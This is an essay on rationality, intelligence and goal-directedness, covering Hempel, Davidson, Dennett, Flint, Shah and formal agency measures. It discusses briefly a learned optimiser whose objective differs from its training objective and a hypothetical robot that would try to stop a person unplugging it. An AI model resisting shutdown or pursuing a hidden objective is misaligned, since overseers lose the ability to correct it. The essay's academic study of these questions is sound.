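For Hempel, rationality is a disposition, like brittleness. A window breaks because a stone hits it and because the glass is brittle. This explanation can look empty, because if "brittle" just means "breaks when struck", we learn only that the window was the sort of thing that breaks. Hempel answered that many dispositions show themselves in several ways. A magnetic iron bar attracts iron filings, and it also turns a compass needle. We learned by observation that these go together, so when we call a bar magnetic because filings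 cling to it, we also predict that it will turn a compass needle.

Rationality can explain acts in this way only if its signs, too, tend to occur together in the same people. If people who respond sensibly to a closed bus route were no more likely than others to ignore sunk costs or judge probabilities well, calling someone rational would not help us predict anything beyond the behaviour we had already seen. Berthet and de Gardelle's review of research on biases did not settle whether rationality is one thing or several, so we also do not know how much Hempel's disposition explains in people.

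### Reasons as causes

Donald Davidson's 1963 essay "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" gives the best-known argument for treating reasons as causes. Suppose the woman's doctor has also told her to walk more. Either reason would make walking appropriate, but she might have acted on only one of them. Dray's schema fits both, so we can't use it to determine which. Davidson argues that she acted on whichever reason caused her to walk. Schumann, in *An anti-causal theory of action as basis for historical explanations*, denies that explanations of human action are causal. Anyone who takes that view needs another account of the difference between having a reason and acting on it.

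Davidson's argument implies that particular beliefs and desires are causes, but not that rationality is one. The woman's belief that no bus was coming and her wish to get to work might be enough to make her walk, without her rationality being a further cause.

In his later work, Davidson gave rationality a different role. If you met someone whose language you didn't know, and she said the same sentence whenever it started to rain, you would guess that it meant "it's raining". You would be assuming that she had noticed the rain and was saying what she believed. If you allowed that she might be wrong about everything, her words could mean anything. Acts raise the same difficulty. Hempel pointed out that we can infer people's goals from what they do only if we assume something about their beliefs, and can infer their beliefs only if we assume something about their goals. If a woman walks to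 the station, that is evidence that she wants to get to work only if she believes the trains are running.

Davidson concluded that we can't interpret anyone without assuming they are mostly rational. He accepted that people make mistakes, but we can identify a mistake only by assuming that most of what surrounds it makes sense. For example, we call the usual answer about Bill the jazz-playing accountant an error because we assume people understood the question. If they took "Bill plays jazz" to mean that he plays jazz and isn't an accountant, they may have made no error.

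This conflicts with Hempel's view that whether someone is rational is an empirical question. If Davidson is right, we could never discover a thoroughly irrational person, because we would have no grounds for crediting her with beliefs. But his argument is about the minimum rationality that anyone with beliefs must have. Some people may still be more rational than others, and the CART tries to measure these differences.

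### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that a system really does have beliefs and desires if we can predict it reliably and extensively by treating it as a rational agent that has them, and that nothing further is needed inside it. He called this way of predicting a system the intentional stance. We can also predict a system from its physics, or from what its designer built it to do, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at seven. Someone playing against a chess computer can't follow the state of millions of circuits, but can often predict its next move by asking what the best move would be.

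Critics objected that this makes beliefs into useful fictions. Dennett replied in "Real Patterns" (1991), using pictures of black and white stripes with some of the dots changed at random. Suppose a picture has 900 dots and 9 of them have been changed. We could record every dot, which takes 900 bits, or describe the stripes and list the exceptions. Ten bits can pick out any one of 900 dots, because 2<sup>10</sup> is 1,024, so the exceptions take 90 bits and the stripes only a few more. For Dennett, the stripes are real because this shorter description exists, whether or not anyone has noticed it. If we chose every dot's colour at random, there would almost certainly be no description this short.

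Calling a system "rational" doesn't always help an observer predict what it will do. One commenter on Wei Dai's post, *What is the difference between rationality and intelligence?*, remarked that a rock is highly efficient at staying in the same place. Saying that the rock wants to stay there doesn't help us predict anything that we couldn't already predict from its weight.

Dennett accepted that, on his view, two observers might describe the same person's behaviour by different patterns, one simpler but with more exceptions, and there might be no further fact about which set of beliefs she really has. Many philosophers find this hard to believe. Those who disagree usually think that beliefs are states of the brain, and that a description is wrong if it doesn't match those states. Rescorla, in *Bayesian Models of the Mind*, discusses a similar choice between realism and instrumentalism about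 theories that explain perception in terms of probabilities.

Some experiments seem to reveal a cause of behaviour rather than just a convenient summary of it. People usually judge whether a shaded shape bulges out or in by assuming that light comes from above. In 2004, Wendy Adams, Erich Graf and Marc Ernst had people touch the shapes while looking at them, with the bulges arranged as if the light came from a slightly different direction. This training changed how people saw the shapes, and the change carried over to a different visual task. That is easier to explain if the assumption about light is something in the brain that both tasks use. The evidence supports treating rationality as a cause in one small part of perception, but it falls far short of showing that a person's choices have a single rational cause.

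### Laws of thought

On the law reading, we needn't look for anything inside the system. Yudkowsky defends this reading in *Toolbox-thinking and Law-thinking* by comparing probability theory with the theory of engines. An engine that takes heat from a source at temperature $T_h$ and releases waste heat at a lower temperature $T_c$ can turn at most this fraction of the heat into work:

$$1-\frac{T_c}{T_h}$$

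A heat engine running between 600 and 300 kelvin can turn at most half of the heat it takes in into work. This limit applies to every such engine, including ones that nobody has designed, and no component of an engine enforces it.

There are similar limits on beliefs. In the earlier example of a rare disease, about 51 people test positive and one of them is ill. Suppose we give all 51 the same probability p of being ill, because we can't tell them apart. We then score each forecast by the square of its distance from the truth, counting illness as 1 and health as 0. The average penalty is:

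$$\tfrac{1}{51}(1-p)^2+\tfrac{50}{51}\,p^2$$

The penalty is lowest, at 0.019, when p is 1/51, or about 2%. The popular answer of 95% has a penalty of 0.88. No other method could do better with the same information, whether or not its user has heard of probability theory.

Yudkowsky separates such laws from advice. Every maze with a way out has a shortest route, but a walker who can't see it may do best to keep her left hand on the wall, which gets her out if walls connect the entrance to the exit. Even if the maze's owner truthfully tells her that the next right turn is on the shortest route, she may be wise to ignore this, because if she leaves her wall once and then goes back to the rule, she could circle a separate block of walls for ever. The writer David Chapman, whom Yudkowsky quotes, regards rationality as a bag of tricks for different situations. The left-hand rule is one of those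 tricks, but we can still measure how much longer its route is than the shortest one.

In *Searching for Bayes-Structure* (2008), Yudkowsky makes the stronger claim that any mind that arrives at true beliefs must be doing something at least roughly Bayesian, which means revising its probabilities in the way that gives 2% for the disease. Suppose a mind at first has no idea which of 1,024 equally likely states an object is in, and later knows exactly which. It has gained 10 bits of information, which must have come from evidence that it processed at least partly in the right direction. His argument describes a limit on minds rather than a force that pushes them, though he writes jokingly of sensing "the Force underlying all cognition".

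A commenter on *Searching for Bayes-Structure* objected that we can express anything in Bayesian terms, just as we can in the programming language C, and that this gives no insight into how the universe works. The supposed law would then be only a label that fits everything, but it does exclude some designs. *The Second Law of Thermodynamics, and Engines of Cognition* points out that the US Patent Office rejects perpetual motion machines without checking how their gears fit together. We could similarly reject a machine that supposedly forecasts the weather in a distant city without receiving any information about weather.

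The objection is more convincing against the claim that the law tells us much about how minds work. A barometer's needle carries information about air pressure, and calling it roughly Bayesian adds little. A lookup table can contain good answers because somebody else worked them out. The information has to come from somewhere, but the law doesn't require the system that uses it to do any reasoning. Obeying the law doesn't guarantee success either, since the dogmatic AIXI obeys it and still performs terribly.

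### Like momentum or like fitness?

There may be more detailed laws still to find. In 2018 the AI researcher Richard Ngo gave the name "realism about rationality" to the view that reasoning and intelligence are more like momentum than evolutionary fitness. Momentum is mass times velocity, so anything with a mass of 2 kilograms moving at 3 metres per second has a momentum of 6 kilogram metres per second, whether it is a brick or a cat. There is no such equation for fitness. White fur helps a hare in snow but endangers it on bare ground, and its value also depends on the hare's predators, habits and other traits.

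Ngo doubted realism about rationality. Human minds, animal minds and neural networks are messy, and he saw no strong reason to expect a simple theory of them. He didn't count AIXI as one, because its brute-force search explains intelligence about as well as physics alone explains biology. He also thought that a much smarter agent could still be a collection of loosely connected parts, so "beliefs" would describe it only approximately. A friend told him that contradictory preferences would break the thinking of a mind that large, a claim about what happens as systems become more capable.

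Salamon, Rayhawk and Kramár (2010), in *How Intelligible is Intelligence?*, had already looked for evidence on a similar question, whether efficient general intelligence follows from simple principles or requires many special tricks. If intelligence required many special tricks, adding more of the same brain tissue shouldn't help much, just as no simple change to the first half of a phone book will produce the numbers in the second half. Yet brain size correlates with intelligence among humans, among rats and across species. Complex learning also evolved separately in several groups, including crows, elephants and relatives of the octopus, which suggests it isn't very hard to evolve.

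Salamon and colleagues concluded only that the evidence weakly favoured simple principles, and some of their evidence counts against them. People are much better at seeing and navigating than at long sums, which suggests that specialised abilities evolve more easily than general ones. Even the weak conclusion may be slightly too strong, because a larger brain could do better by storing more specialised tricks.

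They also discuss the "no free lunch" theorems, which imply that no learning method beats any other when averaged over every possible world. A method can be generally useful only because the actual world has regularities that it exploits. This makes intelligence look a little more like fitness, since both depend on the environment, though the relevant regularities might be simple.

Current AI is hard to interpret on this question. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that AI combines superhuman abilities in some areas with subhuman ones in others and doesn't fit on a single scale from stupid to clever. That counts against treating intelligence as one simple quantity like momentum. But simple learning principles could produce very uneven abilities in a system that learned from uneven data.

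Abram Demski, who helped write the wiki page on bounded rationality, criticised Ngo's post in a review in the comments. He thought rationality probably *was* more like fitness, but that this mattered less than Ngo supposed. Fitness is central to biology even though nobody can write down an equation for a particular animal's fitness. Biologists have built other theories on it, such as kin selection, which explains why animals sometimes make sacrifices for their relatives.

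Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, replied that people can't build very far on imprecise theories. *Something like realism about rationality*, a wiki page about the debate, sets out his argument. An imprecise theory may help with things directly related to it, but real AI systems are at least two levels of abstraction away from theories of rationality. A programmer can write "x + y" without thinking about circuits because computer addition is almost perfectly reliable, and Shah doubted that a theory of rationality would ever be that dependable. His argument is about whether such a theory would help make AI safe, and the theory could be true even if it didn't.

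Ngo's response to Demski is more relevant to whether intelligence and rationality differ. He said he used the word "rationality" because it suggests an ideal. We can call one person more intelligent than another without assuming there is such a thing as perfect intelligence, but we usually do assume there is such a thing as perfect rationality. Ngo suspected that this ideal might make no more sense than perfect fitness, which would presumably belong to an animal that lived forever and had infinitely many offspring.

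This is a real difference in how people use the words, but it may be superficial. Legg and Hutter's equation gives intelligence an ideal too, although which agent ranks highest depends on the reference machine. Bounded optimality always gives a best program once we have chosen a computer and a set of environments. Both concepts seem to have an ideal only once we make these choices.

Ngo later wrote in a comment that he had changed his position dramatically and now endorsed something very close to the realism he had doubted. He added that we should treat sociology and ethics much more like physics. He did not argue for his new position in the comment, so readers have little reason to adopt it on that basis.

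*Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, on the website of a book about the dangers of AI, also argues that we can understand intelligence in principle, though it compares our present knowledge to alchemy. A companion page, *Is intelligence understandable in principle?*, recalls that people once wondered whether anyone could ever understand the "vital force" that animates living things. The comparison gives us reason to hope for a science of intelligence, but less reason to think that rationality is a force, because biologists came to understand life by finding many chemical processes, none of which was a vital force.

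### A thermostat and a chess program

We can try all three readings on the thermostat that turns on the heating when a room falls below 19 degrees. Its temperature sensor is a cause of its success, because the thermostat would stop working without it. But the thermostat never compares heating with not heating, so it contains no process of choosing that we could remove while leaving the sensor and switch intact. The law reading does apply, because any device, existing or future, that keeps a room at 19 degrees in unpredictable weather needs information about the temperature or about whatever changes it.

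We can attribute beliefs and desires to a thermostat, but this doesn't make its behaviour any shorter to describe. "It wants the room to be at 19 degrees and believes that it is colder" is longer than "below 19 degrees, heat". Dennett imagined giving a thermostat more ways to sense and act on its surroundings. If it could also close windows and order fuel, a list of its rules would soon become longer than a statement of its goal.

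The label already makes a chess program's moves much shorter to describe. Suppose the program plays 40 moves in a game and has 30 legal moves to choose from each time. Recording its choices takes 40 × log<sub>2</sub> 30, or about 196 bits. If we can work out the best move each time and the program plays it 36 times, we only need to record the four exceptions. Each exception takes about 5.3 bits to identify the turn and 4.9 to identify the move, or about 41 bits for all four.

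Some laws also apply to chess programs that nobody has written. Suppose the opponent has 30 possible moves, each requiring a different reply. A program that receives only one bit of information about the opponent's move can distinguish at most two cases, so it can guarantee the right reply to at most two of the 30 moves, however clever its programmer is.

Whether rationality is also a cause depends on how the program works. Many chess programs search ahead to give each move a score, then play the move with the highest score. If we replaced the line of code that picks the highest score with one that picks a legal move at random, the program would search as well as before but play terribly. A program that looks up the same moves in a table behaves identically to the original program, but it has no comparison of scores to disable. In a neural network, it is harder to know where to look, though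 researchers sometimes find the causes of particular errors. According to *Is intelligence understandable in principle?*, they found that AIs sometimes call 9.11 greater than 9.9 because they treat the numbers as dates.

By Legg and Hutter's measure, the altered chess program has lost nearly all the intelligence it had at chess, because it now loses its games. It still works out a strong move every turn, and anyone who could read its scores could use them to beat a grandmaster. It seems natural to say that the program has kept its intelligence and lost its rationality, but we can say this only because we looked inside it, since its policy is the same as that of a program that plays at random and has never calculated anything.

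## How can a system be directed at a goal it does not represent?

Unlike the altered chess program, which works out good moves but never acts on them, many things reliably reach some outcome without working anything out. A seedling on a windowsill bends towards the window, and if someone turns the pot, it slowly bends back. A simple thermostat contains a strip of two metals that curls as the room cools, until it touches a contact and switches on the heating. Neither seems to have an explicit goal, since the seedling contains no description of the window and the thermostat contains none of a warm room. Yet the seedling seems to aim at the light in a way that a falling stone doesn't aim at the ground.

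Wei Dai compared definitions of intelligence and instrumental rationality. Both describe success in reaching goals, so they are only as clear as the idea of having a goal. If only rational agents can have goals, anything that is good at achieving its goals is already partly rational. But if everything has goals, including stones, being good at achieving them may not distinguish one thing from another.

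### Purpose as negative feedback

Aristotle would have said that the seedling bends for the sake of the light. Many scientists came to distrust such explanations because they seemed to make a later event (reaching the light) the cause of an earlier one. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) tried to keep the idea of purpose without the backward causation. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, their essay grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The device was unsuccessful, but it led Wiener to think about purpose in terms of negative feedback.

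In negative feedback, the remaining error controls what an object does next. A torpedo that homes in on a ship turns left when the ship is to its left and straightens out as the error shrinks. The current error makes it turn, so no future event has to cause the turn.

Many machines have no purpose in this sense, even if people designed them for one. A clock's hands move in an orderly way, but not towards any final condition. A gun hits a target only if someone aims it.

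The account also explains one way purposeful behaviour can fail. Suppose a machine steers towards a lamp, and each correction is two and a half times the error. If it starts 10 degrees too far left, it will next be 15 degrees too far right, then 22.5 degrees too far left, and it will miss the lamp. Rosenblueth and colleagues compared this with patients who have a disease of the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain. These patients have no obvious difficulty at rest, but when they lift a glass of water to their mouths, their hands swing more and more widely until the water spills. They clearly have a purpose, but the feedback that should serve it works badly.

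Feedback needn't operate all the time. A snake probably strikes at a frog too fast to correct its aim by what it sees on the way. Rosenblueth and colleagues still count the strike as purposeful, because they require signals from the goal only at some point. Cases in which nothing exists to send a signal are harder to deal with. The philosopher Israel Scheffler pointed out in 1959 that a cat may crouch in front of an empty mouse hole. The cat is waiting for a mouse, but no mouse is guiding its behaviour. The natural explanation is that the cat somehow represents a mouse, so purpose can't consist only of feedback from the goal, although it may in a thermostat.

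It can also be unclear what a feedback system's goal is. Yin argues in *Restoring Purpose in Behavior* that organisms are collections of negative-feedback systems that control their perceptual inputs. A thermostat similarly controls the temperature of its own sensor. If someone holds a candle beside the sensor, the heating will go off and the room will get cold. We say that the thermostat's goal is a warm room only because the sensor and the room are usually at the same temperature.

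### Persistence and plasticity

Later writers tried to describe goal-directedness without specifying any mechanism. The best-known attempts are Gerd Sommerhoff's *Analytical Biology* (1950) and the philosopher Ernest Nagel's *The Structure of Science* (1961). This work produced two criteria. A system has plasticity if it can reach the same outcome from different starting points or by different routes, and persistence if it compensates for disturbances along the way. The human body meets both criteria in keeping its temperature near 37 degrees. It shivers on a cold day, but it would have sweated if the day had been hot.

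The standard counterexample is a marble in a bowl. It ends up at the bottom wherever we release it, even if we nudge it on the way down. It therefore seems to have plasticity and persistence, but hardly anyone would say it is trying to reach the bottom.

Nagel replied to cases like this that the disturbance and the correction have to be independent. Cold air doesn't by itself make muscles shiver, and we can imagine a body that got cold and didn't shiver. But pushing the marble up the side of the bowl determines how strongly gravity will pull it back.

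The difference this reply identifies is real, but it depends on which facts we hold fixed. Given the body's anatomy, cold air determines whether the muscles shiver. If we let the bowl's shape vary, the marble might not have come back. Nagel needs a reason to let the anatomy vary while holding the bowl's shape fixed.

### From many starting points to a few end points

Alex Flint, an AI safety researcher, takes the opposite approach in *The ground of optimization* and counts the marble as an optimising system. His definition applies to a whole physical system, including both the thing that acts and whatever it acts on. The system is optimising if it tends to move from any state in a large set, which Flint calls the basin of attraction, to a much smaller set of target states within that basin, and still does so when something disturbs it on the way.

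A ball in a bowl is an optimising system. The basin contains every position in the bowl, the target is the bottom, and the ball gets there even if we change its position or speed. It is a weak optimising system because many disturbances, such as a small barrier, would stop the ball from reaching the bottom. If we add a robot with the goal of getting the ball to the bottom, the robot can lift the ball over the barrier, so the enlarged system copes with more kinds of disturbance. Flint regards the difference between the two systems as one of degree.

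His example from computing is a program that finds the square root of two. It looks for the number x that makes $(x^2-2)^2$ as small as possible, and repeatedly improves its current guess by moving a little way down the slope:

$$x_{\text{new}}=x-0.001\times 4x(x^2-2)$$

If the first guess is 1, the next is 1.004, and the guesses slowly climb to 1.41421. If somebody changes the current guess to 3 while the program is running, the next guess will be 2.916, and the guesses will fall to the same answer. With most programs, overwriting an important variable in the middle of a calculation usually causes a crash or a wrong answer.

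Flint writes that the first guess can be any number, which isn't quite true of this program. A first guess of −1 leads to the negative root, −1.41421. After a first guess of 30, the next is about −78 and the one after that is about 1,800, and the program never recovers. But this fits his general point that every basin has an edge. For example, a tree can regrow from a stump but not from ash.

Flint's definition also deals with a puzzle from Daniel Filan, another AI researcher. A bottle cap keeps water inside a bottle, and the molecules could be in far more places if they could get out. If optimisation just means producing an unlikely arrangement, the cap seems to be optimising. By Flint's definition it isn't, because a molecule placed outside the bottle has no tendency to go back in. The water stays inside only because it starts there, so the target set is no smaller than the basin.

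Filan also points out that a person trying to get rich would fail without a liver, yet it would be absurd to call the liver a money-maximiser. Flint answers that the person and the surrounding economy together are an optimising system, and that we shouldn't expect to find one part of it that does the optimising. The liver is necessary to that system in the way that a fuel pump is necessary for a car to move.

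The definition is less selective than Flint suggests, because it seems to count billiard balls bouncing around a table as an optimising system. Flint says they are not one, because if we move one ball, they all come to rest in different places. But he allows a tree to have many possible final shapes, as long as it reaches its full size in all of them. We could equally take the target set for the billiard table to be all the arrangements in which every ball is stationary. These are a tiny fraction of the possible states, since the balls could have any combination of speeds, and friction brings the balls to rest however we disturb them.

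*Defining optimization* discusses the same difficulty. Most definitions of optimisation include any system that settles into a stable state, although people are usually interested in optimisation because it is surprising or impressive. Excluding the boring cases would make the definition depend on what we already understand, since that affects what we find boring.

### Searching for a good option

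We could instead require the system to contain a goal. In the 2019 paper *Risks from Learned Optimization*, Evan Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimiser only if it searches through possible outputs, plans or similar options for ones that score highly on an objective it explicitly represents. They were concerned about AI training, which searches for a program that does well on some task. The resulting program might also search, and its objective might differ from the one used in training. To ask whether this has happened, we have to distinguish programs that search from programs that are only the result of a search. A bottle cap, for example, does not search for anything, although it is the result of people's search for a shape that would keep water in.

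Both definitions exclude the bottle cap, but they disagree about many other systems. A different program for finding the square root of two tries 1.000, 1.001, 1.002 and so on up to 2.000, scores each number once, and prints the best. This program searches for a good option, but it is easy to disturb. If somebody changes its counter from 1.2 to 1.8 mid-run, it will skip the right answer and print 1.2.

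| System | Flint's definition | Internal search |
|---|---|---|
| Ball in a bowl | Yes, weakly | No |
| Growing tree | Yes | No |
| Thermostat in a heated room | Yes | No |
| Square root by repeated correction | Yes | Yes |
| Square root by trying each number once | No, or only weakly | Yes |
| Bottle cap on a bottle | No | No |

The ball and the correcting program both move downhill until they reach the lowest point. The main difference is that the program contains a formula for the height, whereas the ball rolls on the actual bowl. Hubinger and colleagues' definition therefore depends mainly on whether a system represents an objective, which is not always clear. A thermostat contains no sentence about 19 degrees, but it has a screw that sets the gap between the metal strip and the contact, and it is unclear whether the width of that gap represents 19 degrees.

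Flint calls a system retargetable if a microscopic change would give it a different target and leave it equally good at reaching it. Altering a few bits of memory in a robot that moves vases would make it put them somewhere else. No such change would make a ball roll to a different place. A tree is somewhere in between, because to give it differently shaped leaves we would have to alter the DNA in all its cells. Turning the thermostat's screw is a small change, though not a microscopic one, and it moves the target from 19 degrees to 21. By this test, the thermostat comes closer than the tree to having an explicit goal, even though it never searches for anything.

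Rohin Shah thinks that internal search is neither necessary nor sufficient for goal-directedness. In *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, he writes that many people are goal-directed although their brains have no built-in goal that they use to choose their actions. And an agent could search through its possible actions for one whose name begins with the letter "A". It would consult an explicit criterion every time, but it wouldn't be trying to achieve anything in the world.

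### Every behaviour maximises something

If we can't rely on what is inside a system, we might look at whether it behaves as though it had a goal. Decision theory seems to offer a precise way to do this, by asking whether the system's behaviour maximises expected utility. The trouble is that the answer is always yes. Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, gives a simple construction, which other people had also found. Let h be everything that has happened to an agent so far and a its next action. Then define:

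$$U(h,a)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the agent's policy takes action } a \text{ after } h\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Suppose a robot only twitches left or right, 1,000 times, in an order that somebody chose by tossing coins. We can define a utility function that gives it 1 for each twitch it makes, and a lower total for any other sequence. The robot maximises this function perfectly. We could do the same for a stone or for any person, however foolish, because we derive the utility function from what the agent does. Saying that something acts as if it were maximising utility therefore rules out no behaviour unless we also restrict the utility function.

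Shah was arguing against people who concluded from coherence arguments that a superintelligent AI would pursue goals single-mindedly. These arguments try to show that an agent with inconsistent preferences will follow strategies that leave it worse off than it needed to be. A superintelligent AI would presumably avoid such strategies, so it would look to us like an expected-utility maximiser. But the twitching robot is an expected-utility maximiser too, and it isn't dangerous. In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), Richard Ngo judged Shah broadly correct but thought the issue was more complex. He later lost confidence in the definitions he had used. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* explores the weaker possibility that coherence makes goal-directed behaviour more likely without guaranteeing it.

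The construction is also a problem for instrumental rationality. If we may infer an agent's goals from its behaviour without restrictions, every agent is perfectly rational. Optimisation power has the same weakness. There are 2<sup>1,000</sup> possible sequences of 1,000 twitches, and the robot produces the one that ranks highest by its supposed preferences, so it has achieved 1,000 bits of optimisation. But its universal intelligence is very low, because Legg and Hutter's environments supply the rewards and few of them reward twitching in that order. Universal intelligence therefore differs from instrumental rationality in that we can measure it without knowing what an agent wants, whereas we need an independent way to identify an agent's goals before we can judge whether it is instrumentally rational.

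One way to restrict the utility function is to let it depend only on states of the world, not on the history that led to them. If we count only the drink she ends up with, the person who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to water and water to tea has incoherent preferences, and no utility function can represent them. She does have a utility function over histories, because we can treat "tea, having just given up coffee" and "tea, having just given up water" as different outcomes and assign each its own number.

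But this restriction excludes too much. In the retitled version of his post, *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, Shah objects that utility functions over snapshots of the world can't describe everything that interests us. For example, a chess player may want to win without cheating. The final position on the board can be the same whether she cheated or not, so her goal has to refer to how the position came about.

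### What happens when circumstances change

Shah suggests that goal-directedness shows in how a system behaves in new circumstances. He imagines two programs that play noughts and crosses perfectly. One works out each move from the rules and the current position, and the other looks it up in a table.

Suppose we reverse the rules, so that anyone who gets three in a row loses. The searching program still plays perfectly, because it works out its moves from the new rules. The table still contains moves for the old game, so it will lose to almost anyone. We could have predicted what the searching program would do by assuming that it was trying to win, but the same assumption would have misled us about the table. So Shah proposes that a system is goal-directed if, for some goal, we can predict its behaviour in new circumstances by working out what would best achieve that goal.

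This helps with the twitching robot. Suppose a second robot twitches in the same way but is trying to twitch as much as possible. The difference shows when somebody reaches for the plug. The first robot keeps twitching until it loses power, whereas the second, if it is clever enough, will try to stop the person. This difference also matters for safety, since only the second robot has a reason to resist us.

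The robot in Scott Alexander's *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* also fails the test. It moves around and fires a laser at anything its camera registers as blue, so observers might conclude that it wants to reduce the amount of blue in the world. But if somebody fits a lens that makes yellow things look blue, the robot will shoot yellow things and make no attempt to remove the lens. Alexander thinks it was a mistake to call it a blue-minimising robot. We can predict its behaviour in both situations from the rule "shoot at whatever registers as blue", but this rule describes the robot's actions, not a result that it brings about.

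Shah acknowledges a gap in the test. We can predict the table's behaviour perfectly, even under the reversed rules, by supposing that its goal is to play the moves in the table. If this counts as a goal, every system is goal-directed. Shah wants "human well-being" to count as a goal and "follow this exact policy" not to, but he says he doesn't know how to distinguish the two in theory.

Ronny Fernandez's *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* proposes that a system is goal-directed if the most efficient way to predict it is to model it as maximising some utility function. This test is similar to Dennett's intentional stance, and it counts a chess computer as goal-directed but not a robot that repeats the same twitch for ever. A program could predict the robot by printing "twitch" over and over. A program that modelled the robot as a utility maximiser could simulate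 the whole world and pick whichever action has the consequences that the robot's actions actually have, but it would be much longer and no more accurate.

If "efficient" means the least effort for the person making the prediction, then whether a system is goal-directed depends on the observer. Shah replied that many of his relatives treat their laptops as if they had goals, because they have no better way to predict them, and that this is no reason to fear that the laptops will take over the world. If "efficient" means the shortest program, the answer depends much less on the observer, but it still depends on the programming language, as Kolmogorov complexity does. The choice of language hardly matters for a chess program with thousands of games to predict, but it could determine the answer for a thermostat, whose whole behaviour can be described in one line.

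Requiring a short description excludes "play the moves in the table", because stating that goal in full takes as long as copying out the table. It doesn't exclude "choose actions that begin with the letter A", which is short and predicts the agent's behaviour in any circumstances. To exclude it, we must also require that the goal concern results and not the names of actions. We can test for this by renaming actions. If we rename "advance" as "go forward", the letter-A agent will stop advancing, but an agent trying to cross the room will carry on as before.

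With both requirements, Shah's test is no longer trivial, but we still have to choose which new circumstances to try. A larger table that also contained the right moves for the reversed game would pass the test I have described but fail on a bigger board. For any finite list of changes, there is a table that handles all of them. Someone who cares only about behaviour can accept that such a table is goal-directed in those circumstances. Anyone who finds this absurd probably thinks, as Hubinger and colleagues do, that a goal has to be something inside the system.

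### Goals without rationality

The feedback account and Flint's definition avoid triviality in much the same way, because both depend on what a system would do if we interfered with it. If we hold the twitching robot still for a minute, it doesn't make up the twitches it missed, so it is neither correcting an error nor returning to a target. Flint's definition includes marbles and perhaps billiard tables, which makes it a poor account of purpose in the ordinary sense, but it still excludes many systems, such as a satellite that stays in its new orbit after a push.

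Neither of these definitions requires rationality. A tree has no beliefs that could fit or fail to fit the evidence, and it doesn't choose whether to grow. We can identify its target, and predict that it will regrow after we cut off a branch, without saying that it grows as a rational agent would if it wanted to be tall, though we can also describe it that way.

Internal search requires a little more, since the system has to compare options by how well they score. Even so, a system can represent an objective and search for ways to achieve it without being good at choosing actions that serve it. A chess program that misreads the position of its own queen may thoroughly search thousands of continuations and still lose in ten moves. The altered program from earlier also searches well, but it ignores the result.

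Shah's criterion is the only one that comes close to requiring instrumental rationality. It involves predicting a system's behaviour by working out what would best achieve its goal, which works only if the system usually does something close to that. This makes the criterion hard to apply to agents that are bad at getting what they want. A beginner at chess may care more about winning than a grandmaster does, and may think hard about every move. But if we predict her moves by working out the best ones, we will be wrong most of the time, and we might conclude that she isn't trying to win.

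## Can goal-directedness be measured separately from ability?

A beginner at chess loses because she plays badly, not because she doesn't care about winning. To find out whether intelligence and rationality are distinct in agents generally, it would help to measure how far an agent pursues a goal separately from how good it is at reaching it. Several researchers have proposed formal measures. Most of these measures start from Dennett's idea that agents are things we can predict well by assuming they have goals, but they allow for agents that make mistakes.

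### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns Dennett's idea into a calculation by comparing two ways of predicting a system. A "device" description maps observations directly to actions, as in "if there is a wall in front, turn right". An "agent" description names a goal and predicts that the system will take one of the best actions for that goal with probability 1 − ε, and some other action with probability ε. Because ε is unknown, the calculation averages over its possible values.

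If we start out thinking that the two descriptions are equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{agent}\mid\text{behaviour})=\frac{M_{\text{agent}}}{M_{\text{agent}}+M_{\text{device}}}$$

where each M is the probability that the description gave to the behaviour we saw. A falling stone is better described as a device, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why it falls along a parabola. Part of the Go program AlphaGo is a neural network that plays well even without searching ahead. Describing it as a device would mean listing a huge number of apparently arbitrary weights, whereas "it wants to win" is short.

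Orseau and colleagues tested the method on a triangle that moved around a small grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. Described as an agent, the triangle could have the goal of reaching one of the balloons. Described as a device, it could respond only to its last move and whatever was in front of it. The table gives minus the natural logarithm of the probability that each description assigned to the triangle's path. A lower number means that the description fits the path better, and each difference of 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

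| What the triangle did | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Followed the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reached the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Headed for one balloon, then switched to another | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds that it was an agent were about 940 to 1. When it took nearly twice as long as necessary to reach the blue one, the odds were nearly 100,000 to 1. So the method can recognise an agent that pursues its goal inefficiently, which is what we need for the beginner at chess. But this probability isn't a *degree* of goal-directedness, since it was higher for the clumsy journey than for the perfect one. The clumsy journey provided more evidence because it was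 longer and its target was harder to reach.

The answer also depends on which agents we consider. The triangle that switched balloons counts as an agent only because the calculation allowed its goal to change. With a fixed goal, the agent description scores 92.1, which is worse than the device description's score.

### Would it adapt?

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argue that we should ask what a system *would* do as well as what it does. Their example is a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. The rock seems excellent at stopping water if we look only at what it does, but it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider. They define an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. For example, a firm would set a different price if it learned that its customers cared more about price.

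Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose only 75% of the time and slips to the other side otherwise. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

$$0.75\times0.9+0.25\times0.1=0.7$$

and if it chooses left, its chance is 0.3. Now suppose we move the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and give the mouse enough trials to learn this. If it starts choosing left, its policy depends on what its actions achieve, so it is an agent.

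The same kind of experiment can distinguish ends from means. Suppose we make the mouse equally likely to get cheese wherever it stands. If it then stops adapting to changes in how slippery the ice is, it cared about its position only as a way of getting cheese.

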